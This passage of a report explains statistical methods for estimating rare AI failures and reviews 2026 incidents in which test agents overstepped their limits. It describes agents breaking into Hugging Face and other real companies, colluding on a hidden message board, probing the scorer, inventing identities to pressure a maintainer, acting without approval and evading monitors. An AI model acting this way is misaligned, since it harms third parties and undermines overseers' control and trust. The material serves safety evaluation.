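(*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ) / *n*

Suppose one task in 20,000 contains a credential mismatch, and an agent deletes the database in 2% of those tasks and never otherwise. Its deletion rate is one in a million. If a tester runs 10,000 trials and half of them contain a mismatch, the agent will delete the database about 100 times. To correct for the oversampling, the tester gives each deletion a weight of (1/20,000)/(1/2), or 1/10,000. The weights add up to about 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 trials gives about one in a million again.

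The precision of the estimate depends on how common failures are in the test and how even their weights are. If *r* is the failure rate in the test and *d* is the variance of the failures' weights divided by their squared average, the relative standard error is

√[(1 − *r* + *d*) / (*rn*)]

In ordinary testing, *r* is the true failure rate and *d* is zero, so estimating a rate of one in a million to within about 10% takes 100 million trials. If the altered test produces the failure 1% of the time and the weights are equal, the same precision takes about 10,000 trials. Uneven weights raise that number, to about 100,000 when *d* is 9.

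### When the test misses a failure mode

Now suppose the agent also deletes the database in 5% of tasks that ask it to free up disk space, and one task in 10,000 asks for this. This adds five deletions per million tasks, bringing the true rate to six per million. The tester doesn't know about this failure mode and runs the same test, with credential mismatches in half the trials and ordinary tasks in the other half.

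The 5,000 ordinary tasks have about a 39% chance of including a disk-space task, and a 97.5% chance that none of them ends in a deletion. If none does, the tester sees about 100 deletions with identical weights and reports a rate of one in a million, give or take 10%. The true rate is six times higher, but the tester can't tell that from the results.

In the other 2.5% of tests, a disk-space deletion occurs. Its weight is about 2, because the test made ordinary tasks half as common as they are in use. That one deletion outweighs the other 100 combined and raises the estimate to about 200 in a million, which is 33 times too high. The estimates are right on average, but almost no single estimate is close. The tester would need about 28 million trials to get within 10%, compared with 17 million in an ordinary random test.

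A tester who ran only credential-mismatch tasks would never see the other deletions, no matter how long the test ran. The formula is correct on average only if every input that can make the system fail has some chance of being tested.

### Learning from weaker agents

Testers rarely know in advance which inputs are risky. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind study, proposed learning this from weaker versions of the same agent. An agent fails often while it is still in training, and its developers can record those failures with little extra work. If the finished agent fails in the same kinds of situation, only less often, testers can use the earlier failures to choose which situations to test.

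They tested this on two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car round randomly generated tracks, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The other controlled a humanoid body that had to stay standing from a random starting pose, and a fall counted as a failure. The median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, after training on about 300,000. A random test of 10,000 episodes would have had a 91% chance of showing no falls, and a test as long as the training would still have had a 7% chance of showing none.

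The researchers trained a small neural network on the later part of the training record to predict the chance of failure for each track or pose. To find a failure, they drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
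| Episodes to find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median saving | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Saving | 14 times | 34 times |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents, and those for estimating the failure rate are the episodes needed to come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. For the humanoid, finding a failure took 77 hours with random testing and about an hour and a quarter with the predictor, most of it spent training the predictor.

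Using predicted risk to choose tests reduces the number needed much less for estimating a failure rate than for finding a single failure, because an estimate has to cover all the ways of failing. Always choosing the riskiest pose would therefore not work. Uesato and colleagues sampled each pose in proportion to its natural frequency times the square root of its predicted risk, which gives the most precise estimate if the predictions are right. Relative to its natural frequency, a pose with a predicted risk of 1 in 100 is sampled ten times as often as one with a predicted risk of 1 in 10,000.

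The predictor doesn't have to get the failure rate right. A predictor trained on weaker agents might give probabilities that are all ten times too high for a stronger agent, but the riskiest poses would still be the same, and the estimate would not change because the factor of ten cancels out of the weights. The weaker agents' failures are used to choose which poses to test, and the failure rate is estimated from trials of the stronger agent.

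### Old failures as a list and as a pattern

A simpler method is to rerun every situation in which the agent failed during training. For the median humanoid agent, this took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, which is fewer than random testing needed but about 300 times as many as the predictor needed. One humanoid agent had learned to handle all of those situations but still fell from other poses. A developer who tests a new model only on its predecessor's recorded failures could likewise be misled into thinking that an underlying weakness is gone.

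Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. Later versions were sometimes less reliable than earlier ones. Random testing found no failures in 36 of the 50 versions, so a developer would have had no basis for choosing among them. The version chosen with the predictor's help was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have picked on average. An earlier version's failures were useful for predicting where a later version would fail, but its failure rate was a poor predictor of how often the later version would fail.

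This method assumes that weaker and stronger agents fail in related ways. The assumption held well enough in both simulations. The researchers' estimates agreed with the results of 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million random humanoid episodes, which would have been unlikely if the predictor had missed an important failure mode. But all the weaker agents came from the same training run as the final agent, or from closely related runs, and had the same body and task. A new language model can differ from its predecessor in training data, size and tools.

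If the assumption fails, the predictor assigns a low risk to situations in which only the new agent fails. The test then rarely includes those situations, and the estimate will usually be too low, as with the disk-space tasks. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running a random test, which at most doubles the amount of testing, and relying on it if it finds several failures. This protects against a new failure mode that is fairly common, but the random test will probably also miss one that occurs once in a million episodes.

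### From agents to language models

For language models, much of this work began at the Alignment Research Center, whose researchers want to estimate the chance of a catastrophic output without waiting for one. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton built a benchmark for this problem. A small model is given a random string of tokens (words or word fragments) and outputs the most likely next token. The task is to estimate how often it will output a particular token when the true rate is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton found the true rates by running the models on about 4.3 billion random strings.

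They tried two kinds of method. The first uses importance sampling to search for strings that produce the token. The second works on the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. It splits each recorded activation into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, so 1,000 recorded activations give a million artificial ones.

Later methods differ mainly in what they sample. Some still vary the input, while others fix the input and estimate the probability that the model will give a bad answer to it (the elicitation probability from the previous section). The table compares one early method with four from 2026.

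| Method | What the tester samples | Largest model tested | Rarest event checked against a known rate | Cost of one estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input search | Random strings of tokens | 4 layers | About 1 in a billion | 1 to 2 minutes | Often finds no failing input and gives an estimate of zero |
| Multilevel splitting | Internal activations | 4 layers | About 1 in a billion | About 7 minutes | Too low when it misjudges how extreme activations can be |
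| Altered copy | Answers to one question | About 14 billion parameters | About 1 in 10,000 | 500 to 1,000 answers | Needs examples of the failure to build the copy |
| Iterative surrogate | Continuations of one prompt | 2.6 billion parameters | About 1 in a billion | Training a copy, then 128 or more texts | Misses routes to the failure that the training signal ignores |
| Markov chain sampling | Whole texts, changed step by step | A small model trained on children's stories | Only what ordinary sampling could reach | Many complete texts | Tends to stay near texts it has already found |

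The times come from tests on a two-layer model. No method in the table has been accurate on a model of useful size for events that resemble real failures and are much rarer than 1 in 10,000. The methods that reached one in a billion did so for harmless events, such as the appearance of a particular token.

### Splitting one rare event into many common ones

Adaptive multilevel splitting estimates a very small probability as a product of larger ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies it to Wu and Hilton's benchmark. The method starts with 2,000 activations and scores each by how close the model comes to outputting the target token. It keeps the best 40%, and the lowest score among them becomes the threshold. It then copies the kept activations until there are 2,000 again and changes the copies at random without letting any score fall below the threshold.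 Each further round repeats the process with a higher threshold. After 15 rounds in which 40% survive, the estimated probability is 0.4¹⁵, or about one in a million, although the tester never measured a probability smaller than 40%.

The random moves require a formula for how realistic an activation is. The researchers fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to about 65,000 recorded activations, and the method's worst underestimates occurred where the distribution fit the tail poorly. Extreme value statisticians have the same difficulty with financial losses. The sampler can also reach activations that no actual text would produce.

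The researchers ran the method five times on each of 264 targets, including some on which it was known to do badly. The five estimates for a target typically agreed to within about 25%, but the errors varied between targets by a factor of 5 in the best setting and more than 1,000 in the worst. A tester who repeated an estimate to check it could easily have mistaken this close agreement for accuracy.

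Chemists use *weighted ensemble sampling* to simulate rare changes in molecules. The method gives each simulated run a weight, replaces runs that are progressing towards the event with several copies that share the weight, and merges runs that aren't. The event's estimated probability is the total weight of the runs that end in it. Applying the method to AI failures requires a measure of progress towards the failure and a way to restart a run from the middle. An agent's run in a simulated environment could meet both requirements, but few severe failures have an obvious measure of progress.

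### Which error is worse?

To compare such methods, researchers need a score that works for rates from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Two common scores are undefined when the estimate is zero, as it often was for the input searches. Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring them, but the adjustment used the true rates, which a developer would not know.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* introduces a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting an honest estimate. For a true rate *q* and an estimate *p*, the penalty is

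∫ (*t* − *q*)(*t* + ε)^(−α) d*t*, taken from *q* to *p*

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when *p* is zero, and α sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. When the penalties are rescaled so that very rare events count as much as less rare ones, α = 1.5 penalizes underestimates and overestimates equally. With α = 2, the penalty for an estimate ten times too low is about five times the penalty for one ten times too high. For errors of a factor of 1,000, it is about 170 times as large.

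The ranking of the two activation methods depends on α. With α = 1.5, splitting had a lower average penalty than Wu and Hilton's recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about the same on the two-layer model. With α = 2, recombination had the lower average penalty on all three, by a factor of 5 to 85, because it tends to overestimate and so avoids the most heavily penalised errors. A developer deciding whether to release a model should probably prefer the second ranking, since underestimates are more dangerous. But a method that always overestimates is little help in deciding which of many failures to fix first.

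The true rates are uncertain too. A token with a rate of one in a billion appeared about four times in Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion trials, so its measured rate has a standard error of nearly 50%, which is small compared with most of the methods' errors.

### Sampling answers from an altered copy

The method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* comes closest to measuring failures that developers worry about. The researchers gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. They made a copy of each model, altered to give harmful answers more often. They then sampled answers from the copy and weighted each one by the probability that the original model would give it, divided by the probability that the copy would.

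They first sampled 10,000 ordinary answers to each request. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of requests, but 74% of requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 1.6% and 64%. Llama looked safer than Qwen with few samples per request, but less safe after 1,000. The model that fails less often on a normal test can therefore be the one more prone to rare failures.

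Estimates from the altered copies mostly agreed with the 10,000-answer results and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so 500 answers were enough to estimate a rate of around 1 in 10,000. But at that rate, 10,000 answers contain only one harmful answer on average, and finding one is compatible with any true rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The researchers also excluded from the comparison any request that produced no harmful answers among the 10,000. The method produced much smaller estimates too, including one of 5 in a trillion, but there was no way to check those.

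Small changes in wording had large effects. The researchers had another language model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to deceive the tested model. The request with an estimated rate of 5 in a trillion had a rewrite with an estimated rate of 1.5 in 1,000. Ordinary sampling confirmed the general pattern. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of a subset of original requests and to 61% of their riskiest rewrites. An accurate rate for one exact wording is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave when users phrase the same request differently.

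The study then used the estimates to forecast the worst risk among new requests. If *F* is the share of tested requests with a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new requests exceeds the threshold is 1 − *F*ⁿ. If 1% of tested requests exceed it, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new ones will. The forecasts closely matched the results, but the new requests were very similar to the tested ones, which made forecasting easier. The study randomly assigned 30% of the rewrites to the test and treated the other 70% as new. With 25 rewrites per request, almost every original request had some in both groups. The formula also can't forecast a risk higher than any in the test, so a developer would have to extrapolate to forecast higher risks.

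### Training the copy in rounds

The researchers needed examples of harmful answers to build the altered copies. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that for a very rare failure, finding examples is as hard as the original problem. They instead adjust a copy of the model over many rounds using a *surrogate*, a score that rises as the model gets closer to the failure, even if the failure has never occurred. A penalty keeps the copy from drifting too far from the original model.

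The surrogate doesn't have to match the failure exactly. For example, the failure might be an agent gaining extra permissions and then issuing a destructive command. A surrogate that rewards only the command will also favour runs in which the agent lacks the permissions. Those runs waste samples, but they count as zero and don't distort the estimate. A surrogate that covers only some of the routes to the failure is much worse, because the copy then concentrates on those routes and the estimate leaves out the others.

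Yang and colleagues explain why such a gap is hard to notice. Testers usually check an estimate by looking at how even the weights are. But when the copy rarely produces a text, that text and its large weight are missing from the sample, so the remaining weights look even. The penalty limits how strongly the copy favours a few routes, but it cannot recover a route that the surrogate misses.

The researchers tested the method on more than 300 events in GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). Most events were the appearance of one chosen token in a short text. Every ordinary run helps estimate the true rate of such an event, even if the token never appears, because the model's probabilities show how likely it was at each step. The researchers could therefore check rates of one in a billion without the 100 billion runs that ordinary sampling would need for 10% precision,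 but this shortcut isn't available for failures such as a deleted database.

For events with rates between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the compute used to train the copy. With 128 texts per estimate in GPT-2, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. This precision would be poor for a common failure, but it is enough to distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in a billion.

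*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), by Dorman and colleagues, uses *Markov chain Monte Carlo* instead of training a copy. This method changes a text a little at a time and tends to keep changes that move it towards the event. The paper studies properties such as unusual readability in a model trained on simple children's stories. When Yang and colleagues tried the approach on events with known rates, it found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They suggest that small changes rarely lead from one isolated group of such texts to another. They were testing a rival to their own method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

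Any method that samples from an altered copy of a model has trouble with long outputs, because the weight of a text is a product of one factor per token. If the copy's probability for each token differs from the original's by 5%, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 11 over 50 tokens and about 40 billion over 500. Yang and colleagues tested texts of at most 50 tokens, but an agent's run can be thousands of times longer.

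### A defined failure and access to the model

All of these methods estimate how often a test for failure gives a positive result, so the developer has to write the test in advance. For a rare failure, the test must almost never raise a false alarm. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the estimate will on average be at least one in 10,000, even if the true rate is one in a million. Sampling from an altered copy of the model makes such a grader harder to spot, because the copy rarely gives ordinary answers. Most estimates will therefore contain no false alarms, and a few will be far too high.

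The tester must also know how common each kind of input is in real use. In the first example, the weight of a deletion depended on credential mismatches occurring in one task in 20,000. If the true share is ten times higher, so is the deletion rate. Developers can measure this share from records of ordinary use, even if those records contain no failures. This is one way an old model's record remains useful for a new one, though the share may change if users give the new model different work.

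Many outside testers cannot use these methods because they lack the necessary access to the new model. Making altered copies requires the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish for their leading models. Uesato and colleagues' method requires less access, since a tester only has to start the agent in chosen situations and see whether it fails. But it also requires a record of failures by similar agents, which the developer usually holds. In every study here, the researchers estimated a model's failure rate from that model's own outputs or activations, and used older or weaker models only to decide where to look for failures.

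After Replit's agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, any tester could have run new agents on similar tasks. But the PocketOS deletion began with a credential mismatch, and a test built around code freezes would have contained few tasks with one. Its estimate could have looked precise while missing this kind of failure.

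## The severe incidents of 2026 and the test results before them

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each reported that AI agents had attacked real organisations or people during cybersecurity tests. The testers had switched off some of the safeguards that ordinary users get, to measure everything the models could do. None of the three expected the attacks, although each had months of earlier test results.

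### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to attack a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

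According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The research model had almost no record from ordinary use, and OpenAI analysed the record from its training only after the attack. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, while the rate of the more serious kind, such as passing on data that agents should not have shared, rose sharply. This evidence comes from a single run, and OpenAI looked for the pattern because it already knew what had happened. Still, few published results show so directly that severe failures can become more common while the overall failure rate stays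 flat.

A record of customer use would have misled a forecaster in a different way. After the attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the instructions and software of OpenAI's coding product could reduce that rate to less than 1% of its usual level. A rate measured in the product could therefore have been more than 100 times too low for the research setting where the attack happened.

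The choice of tasks mattered too. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. ExploitGym had estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be attacked in the intended way. A forecaster who knew this could have looked separately at how agents behaved on impossible tasks, because an average over the whole test hides that behavior.

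Agents also influenced one another. About 20% of those on the message board were taking part in the attack when one agent first managed to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and the share then rose quickly to over 90%. An ordinary failure rate assumes that each run succeeds or fails independently. Suppose instead that each agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance of making a breakthrough, and that every agent in contact with it then joins in. If 20,000 agents run in separate groups of 100, about 1% of them will take part in an attack on average, compared with 86% if all 20,000 can communicate. Each agent's chance of making a breakthrough is the same in both cases.

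The two reports differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. A test only for stolen answers might have missed much of this activity. The counts are estimates, because the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read. They caught the model making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

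### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's internal incidents gave much clearer warning than any rate:

- On 8 May, an agent in training needed files it could not reach. It tried to break into an internal service and failed.
- On 12 May, an agent left the first message for other agents on that service.
- On 26 May, agents used the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access.
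- On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the service. An alert the next day led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that it did not have to stop.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity made the service crash. OpenAI found the break-in, rebuilt the service and resumed its tests on 7 July.

The attack on Hugging Face began four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the messages between agents meant. It also says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

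These events resemble the precursors that nuclear regulators study, because each brought the agents closer to a serious attack. A precursor analyst would still want to know how many similar events did not lead to an attack. Suppose a security team gets 200 alerts a year like the one on 27 June, and one of them precedes a serious attack. The chance of an attack after any one alert is then 0.5%. That is too low to predict an attack with any confidence, but it may be high enough to justify pausing a test, since a pause causes little disruption.

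The incidents were also roughly in line with published test results. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found that agents had cheated in at least 16% of their successful runs on tasks requiring eight hours or more. It also analysed 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour, about 25 of which involved deception. A reader could have concluded in May that agents would often break rules on long, hard tasks, but could not have worked out from the 16% figure how often they would do so by attacking another company.

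### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in six of them. Anthropic counts these as three incidents because Claude attacked the same company in four of the runs.

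In those four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and then used credentials stolen from one of them. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 2 per 100,000. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval is roughly 0.4 to 6 per 100,000. Counting all six runs instead of the three incidents gives 4.3 per 100,000, with an interval of 1.6 to 9.3. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. If it came from the same set of runs, the incident rate would rise to 2.8 per 100,000.

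Before the review, Anthropic knew of no such failures because nobody had examined the runs closely enough. By the rule of three, 141,006 runs with no known failures would have put the rate below 2.1 per 100,000 with 95% confidence, which is half the share of runs that the review later identified. The earliest failures dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed them either.

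A more serious problem with the interval of 0.4 to 6 is that Anthropic does not report how many runs had internet access by mistake. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about internet access, so machines that should have been offline were online. Claude had almost no chance of attacking a real company from an offline machine. The chance was higher from an online one, but outsiders can't calculate how much higher without the number of affected runs. The table shows what the six runs would imply under different assumptions.

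| Runs with open internet access (assumed) | Breach rate in those runs | Expected breaches if all 141,006 runs had been online |
|---|---|---|
| 141,006 | 0.004% | 6 |
| 10,000 | 0.06% | 85 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | about 850 |
| 100 | 6% | about 8,500 |

The three incidents also share one cause, so for forecasting they are closer to a single event. The top of the 95% interval is 14 times the bottom for three independent events, and 220 times the bottom for one. Even the wider interval is valid only if misunderstandings keep happening at the same rate and expose a similar number of runs. If Anthropic checks every connection from now on, the next 141,006 runs may contain no breaches, but a similar mistake with a larger set of tests could produce hundreds.

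### Ten runs out of 122

AISI found its incident a week after OpenAI's disclosure. It had run seven models a total of 122 times on simulated networks, giving them internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all aimed at real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

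Agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs (8.2%), with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15% if the runs are independent. The rate varied widely between models. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs combined, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. As at OpenAI, the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

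AISI had published a rate for milder misconduct only days earlier. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat, which AISI defines as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. These figures were reason to expect that agents would overstep their instructions, but anyone using them to guess which developer's model would cause the more serious trouble would probably have picked Sol. That guess would have been wrong, though Mythos 5 is a different model from Mythos Preview, so the error may reflect a change between versions more than a weak link between cheating and severe misconduct.

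AISI had never seen an agent try to deceive real people, so its previous rate for this was zero. It admits it judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In effect, it used the previous-rate baseline to decide how much access to give agents.

Nearly impossible tasks may have contributed here as well. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going outside the task. But some agents took unsanctioned actions even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution. According to OpenAI's account of the same tests, AISI authorised attacks only on the simulated networks but did not explicitly tell the agents how they could use the internet.

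Put side by side, the three cases give very different rates of unauthorised action against real targets:

| Tester | Runs | Runs with such actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Tens of thousands | About 700 | 0.7% to 3.5%, for totals of 100,000 to 20,000 |
| Anthropic, runs reviewed in July | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |
| AISI, July | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |

AISI's share is almost 2,000 times Anthropic's. The models and tasks differed, and Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, while AISI also counted failed attempts. But the most important difference is probably that AISI gave every agent internet access, whereas Anthropic accidentally gave it to an unknown number. No tester's share would be a sensible forecast for either of the other two.

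### Two tests, two opposite trends

In September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which models face difficult or impossible tasks. The company built the test from the lessons of the Hugging Face attack. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, Sol went beyond its permitted targets in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%.

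AISI's tests of a pre-release version of Astra suggest the opposite. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Astra completed unrequested attacks on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust. AISI simulated everything, so no real system was at risk. The percentages are consistent with 14 of 48 runs for Astra and 3 of 48 for Sol. If those were the counts, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

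Sol's rate would have been a poor forecast for Astra on either test. It was far too high on OpenAI's test and too low by a factor of 4.6 on AISI's. Socket, a software security company, reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings, although the system card included them. Socket also reports that Astra created fake identities in these tests and sometimes asked for permission, then went ahead without getting human approval.

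Both results could be right. OpenAI modelled its test on an incident it had studied closely, and it had announced in August that it was expanding training against unauthorised actions. Astra may have learned to behave well in situations like that incident without becoming equally careful elsewhere.

Greater skill could also explain part of AISI's result. The share of runs with a completed attack equals the share in which the model tries one multiplied by the share of attempts that succeed. If both models tried in 30% of runs, and Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%, the totals would be about 6% and 29%. With these invented success rates, completed attacks are several times more common for Astra even though both models try equally often, and a developer who measured only attempts would see no difference between them.

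### Fewer failures and more risk

Anthropic argued in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that a new model can fail less often than its predecessor and still do more harm, because it is more capable and people trust it with more.

Suppose a new model fails half as often as the old one, but users give it four times as many tasks and each failure does five times as much damage. Expected harm then rises tenfold. It would stay level only if the failure rate fell to a twentieth of the old one.

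Astra fits the first half of this argument reasonably well. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, it received fewer than half as many severe flags as Sol. Yet OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes that the model has reached the company's "critical" level of cyber capability, partly because it found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to take full control. An unauthorised attack by Astra could reach targets that Sol could not. Nobody has measured the average harm per failure for either model, so it is unknown whether the fall in flags outweighs the rise in capability.

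In Anthropic's own incidents, Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The research model, which was the newest, behaved better and stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but by then it had already broken in. Anthropic takes the improvement as a hopeful sign but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

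The argument has limits, since a developer can keep a model's permissions narrow even if the model behaves well. OpenAI says a model with Astra's abilities needs safeguards against both malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions. If those safeguards work, the harm per failure may not rise. A lower failure rate also reduces expected harm if everything else stays the same, so the argument is no reason to prefer a worse-behaved model.

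Some critics doubt that the lower rates are good news. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on LessWrong, argues that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour is a warning sign. It also notes that Astra can evade internal monitors in sabotage tests, so some of its failures may go uncounted.

### Which failures become public

These cases became public because they were severe and someone found them. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems and disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Anthropic looked for breaches because OpenAI had reported one. Disclosures therefore clustered in July and August, but this is weak evidence that failures became more frequent then, since one of Anthropic's cases had gone unnoticed since April.

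Outsiders also cannot easily calculate rates from these cases. OpenAI removed the exact number of agents from the report by Wijk and colleagues, citing intellectual property. It also set the dates they could investigate, and their remit did not include whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. Most companies that run agents do not publish the number of runs or the number of failures.

All three cases also come from cybersecurity tests, where the agents had orders to attack something and lacked some of the usual safeguards. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did, and AISI sees no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. The failure rates in these tests should therefore be much higher than those ordinary customers see. But testers can review complete transcripts, while a failure in a customer's system may leave no record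 that anyone reviews. The PocketOS deletion became known because the company's founder described it publicly.

Selection affects even AISI's figure, which has a known number of runs. The 122 runs come from the evaluation in which the incident occurred, and AISI would have had no reason to publish an incident report about an evaluation without an incident. It is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. If it had carried out 50 evaluations of this size and the other 49 contained no unsanctioned actions, the share of runs with such actions would fall from 8.2% to 0.16%.

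## Expert judgement and risk models where no record exists

No epidemic is known to have been started by terrorists with an AI system's help, so nobody can calculate a rate for such events. Nuclear regulators had a similar problem after 1966, when experts recognised that a core meltdown could breach the barriers around a large reactor. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on LessWrong, recounts that the regulators then had to argue that such accidents were improbable enough, which required estimates of their probability. Engineers produced these estimates by breaking the accident into smaller events, measuring how often the common ones happened and asking experts about the rest.

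### Three steps to a lost database

A *fault tree* starts from the failure and works back to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all be present, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. An *event tree* starts from an initiating event, such as a loss of coolant, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works (*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). The analysts who score near misses at reactors rely on such models.

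Suppose an agent destroys a customer's live data only when three things are true of a task:

1. The agent gets stuck and looks for another way in. Tests put this at 1 task in 100.
2. Credentials that allow deletion are within its reach. A survey of customers' systems puts this at 1 in 100.
3. The system deletes without asking for confirmation and has no separate backup. Experts guess 1 in 100.

Multiplying the three gives one lost database per million tasks. If the credentials could be in either of two places, the second step would need an OR gate. For independent chances *A* and *B*, the probability of that step would be *A* + *B* − *AB*.

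But the three steps may share a cause. If one task in 1,000 takes place in a carelessly configured system, where each step has a 50% chance of happening, all three happen together in an eighth of those tasks. That adds 125 lost databases per million tasks and brings the true rate to about 126. Yet the careless systems account for only 5% of the cases of each step, so a tester who measured the steps separately would hardly notice these systems. At PocketOS, the stray credentials, the missing confirmation and the badly placed backups were all part of one setup.

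The remedy is to estimate the rate of each step only among cases where the earlier steps have happened. In this example, the agent gets stuck in 1% of tasks, credentials are within reach in 3.4% of those, and the deletion goes through in 37% of the tasks where both are true. Multiplying these rates gives the correct combined rate. But to measure the 37%, the tester needs tasks that meet the first two conditions, and only about one in 3,000 does. If the tester knows only that each of the three steps has a rate of 1%, and assumes nothing about how they are related, the tester can conclude only that the combined rate is no higher than 1%.

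### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

The most detailed published attempt for AI comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, the expected annual loss is

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

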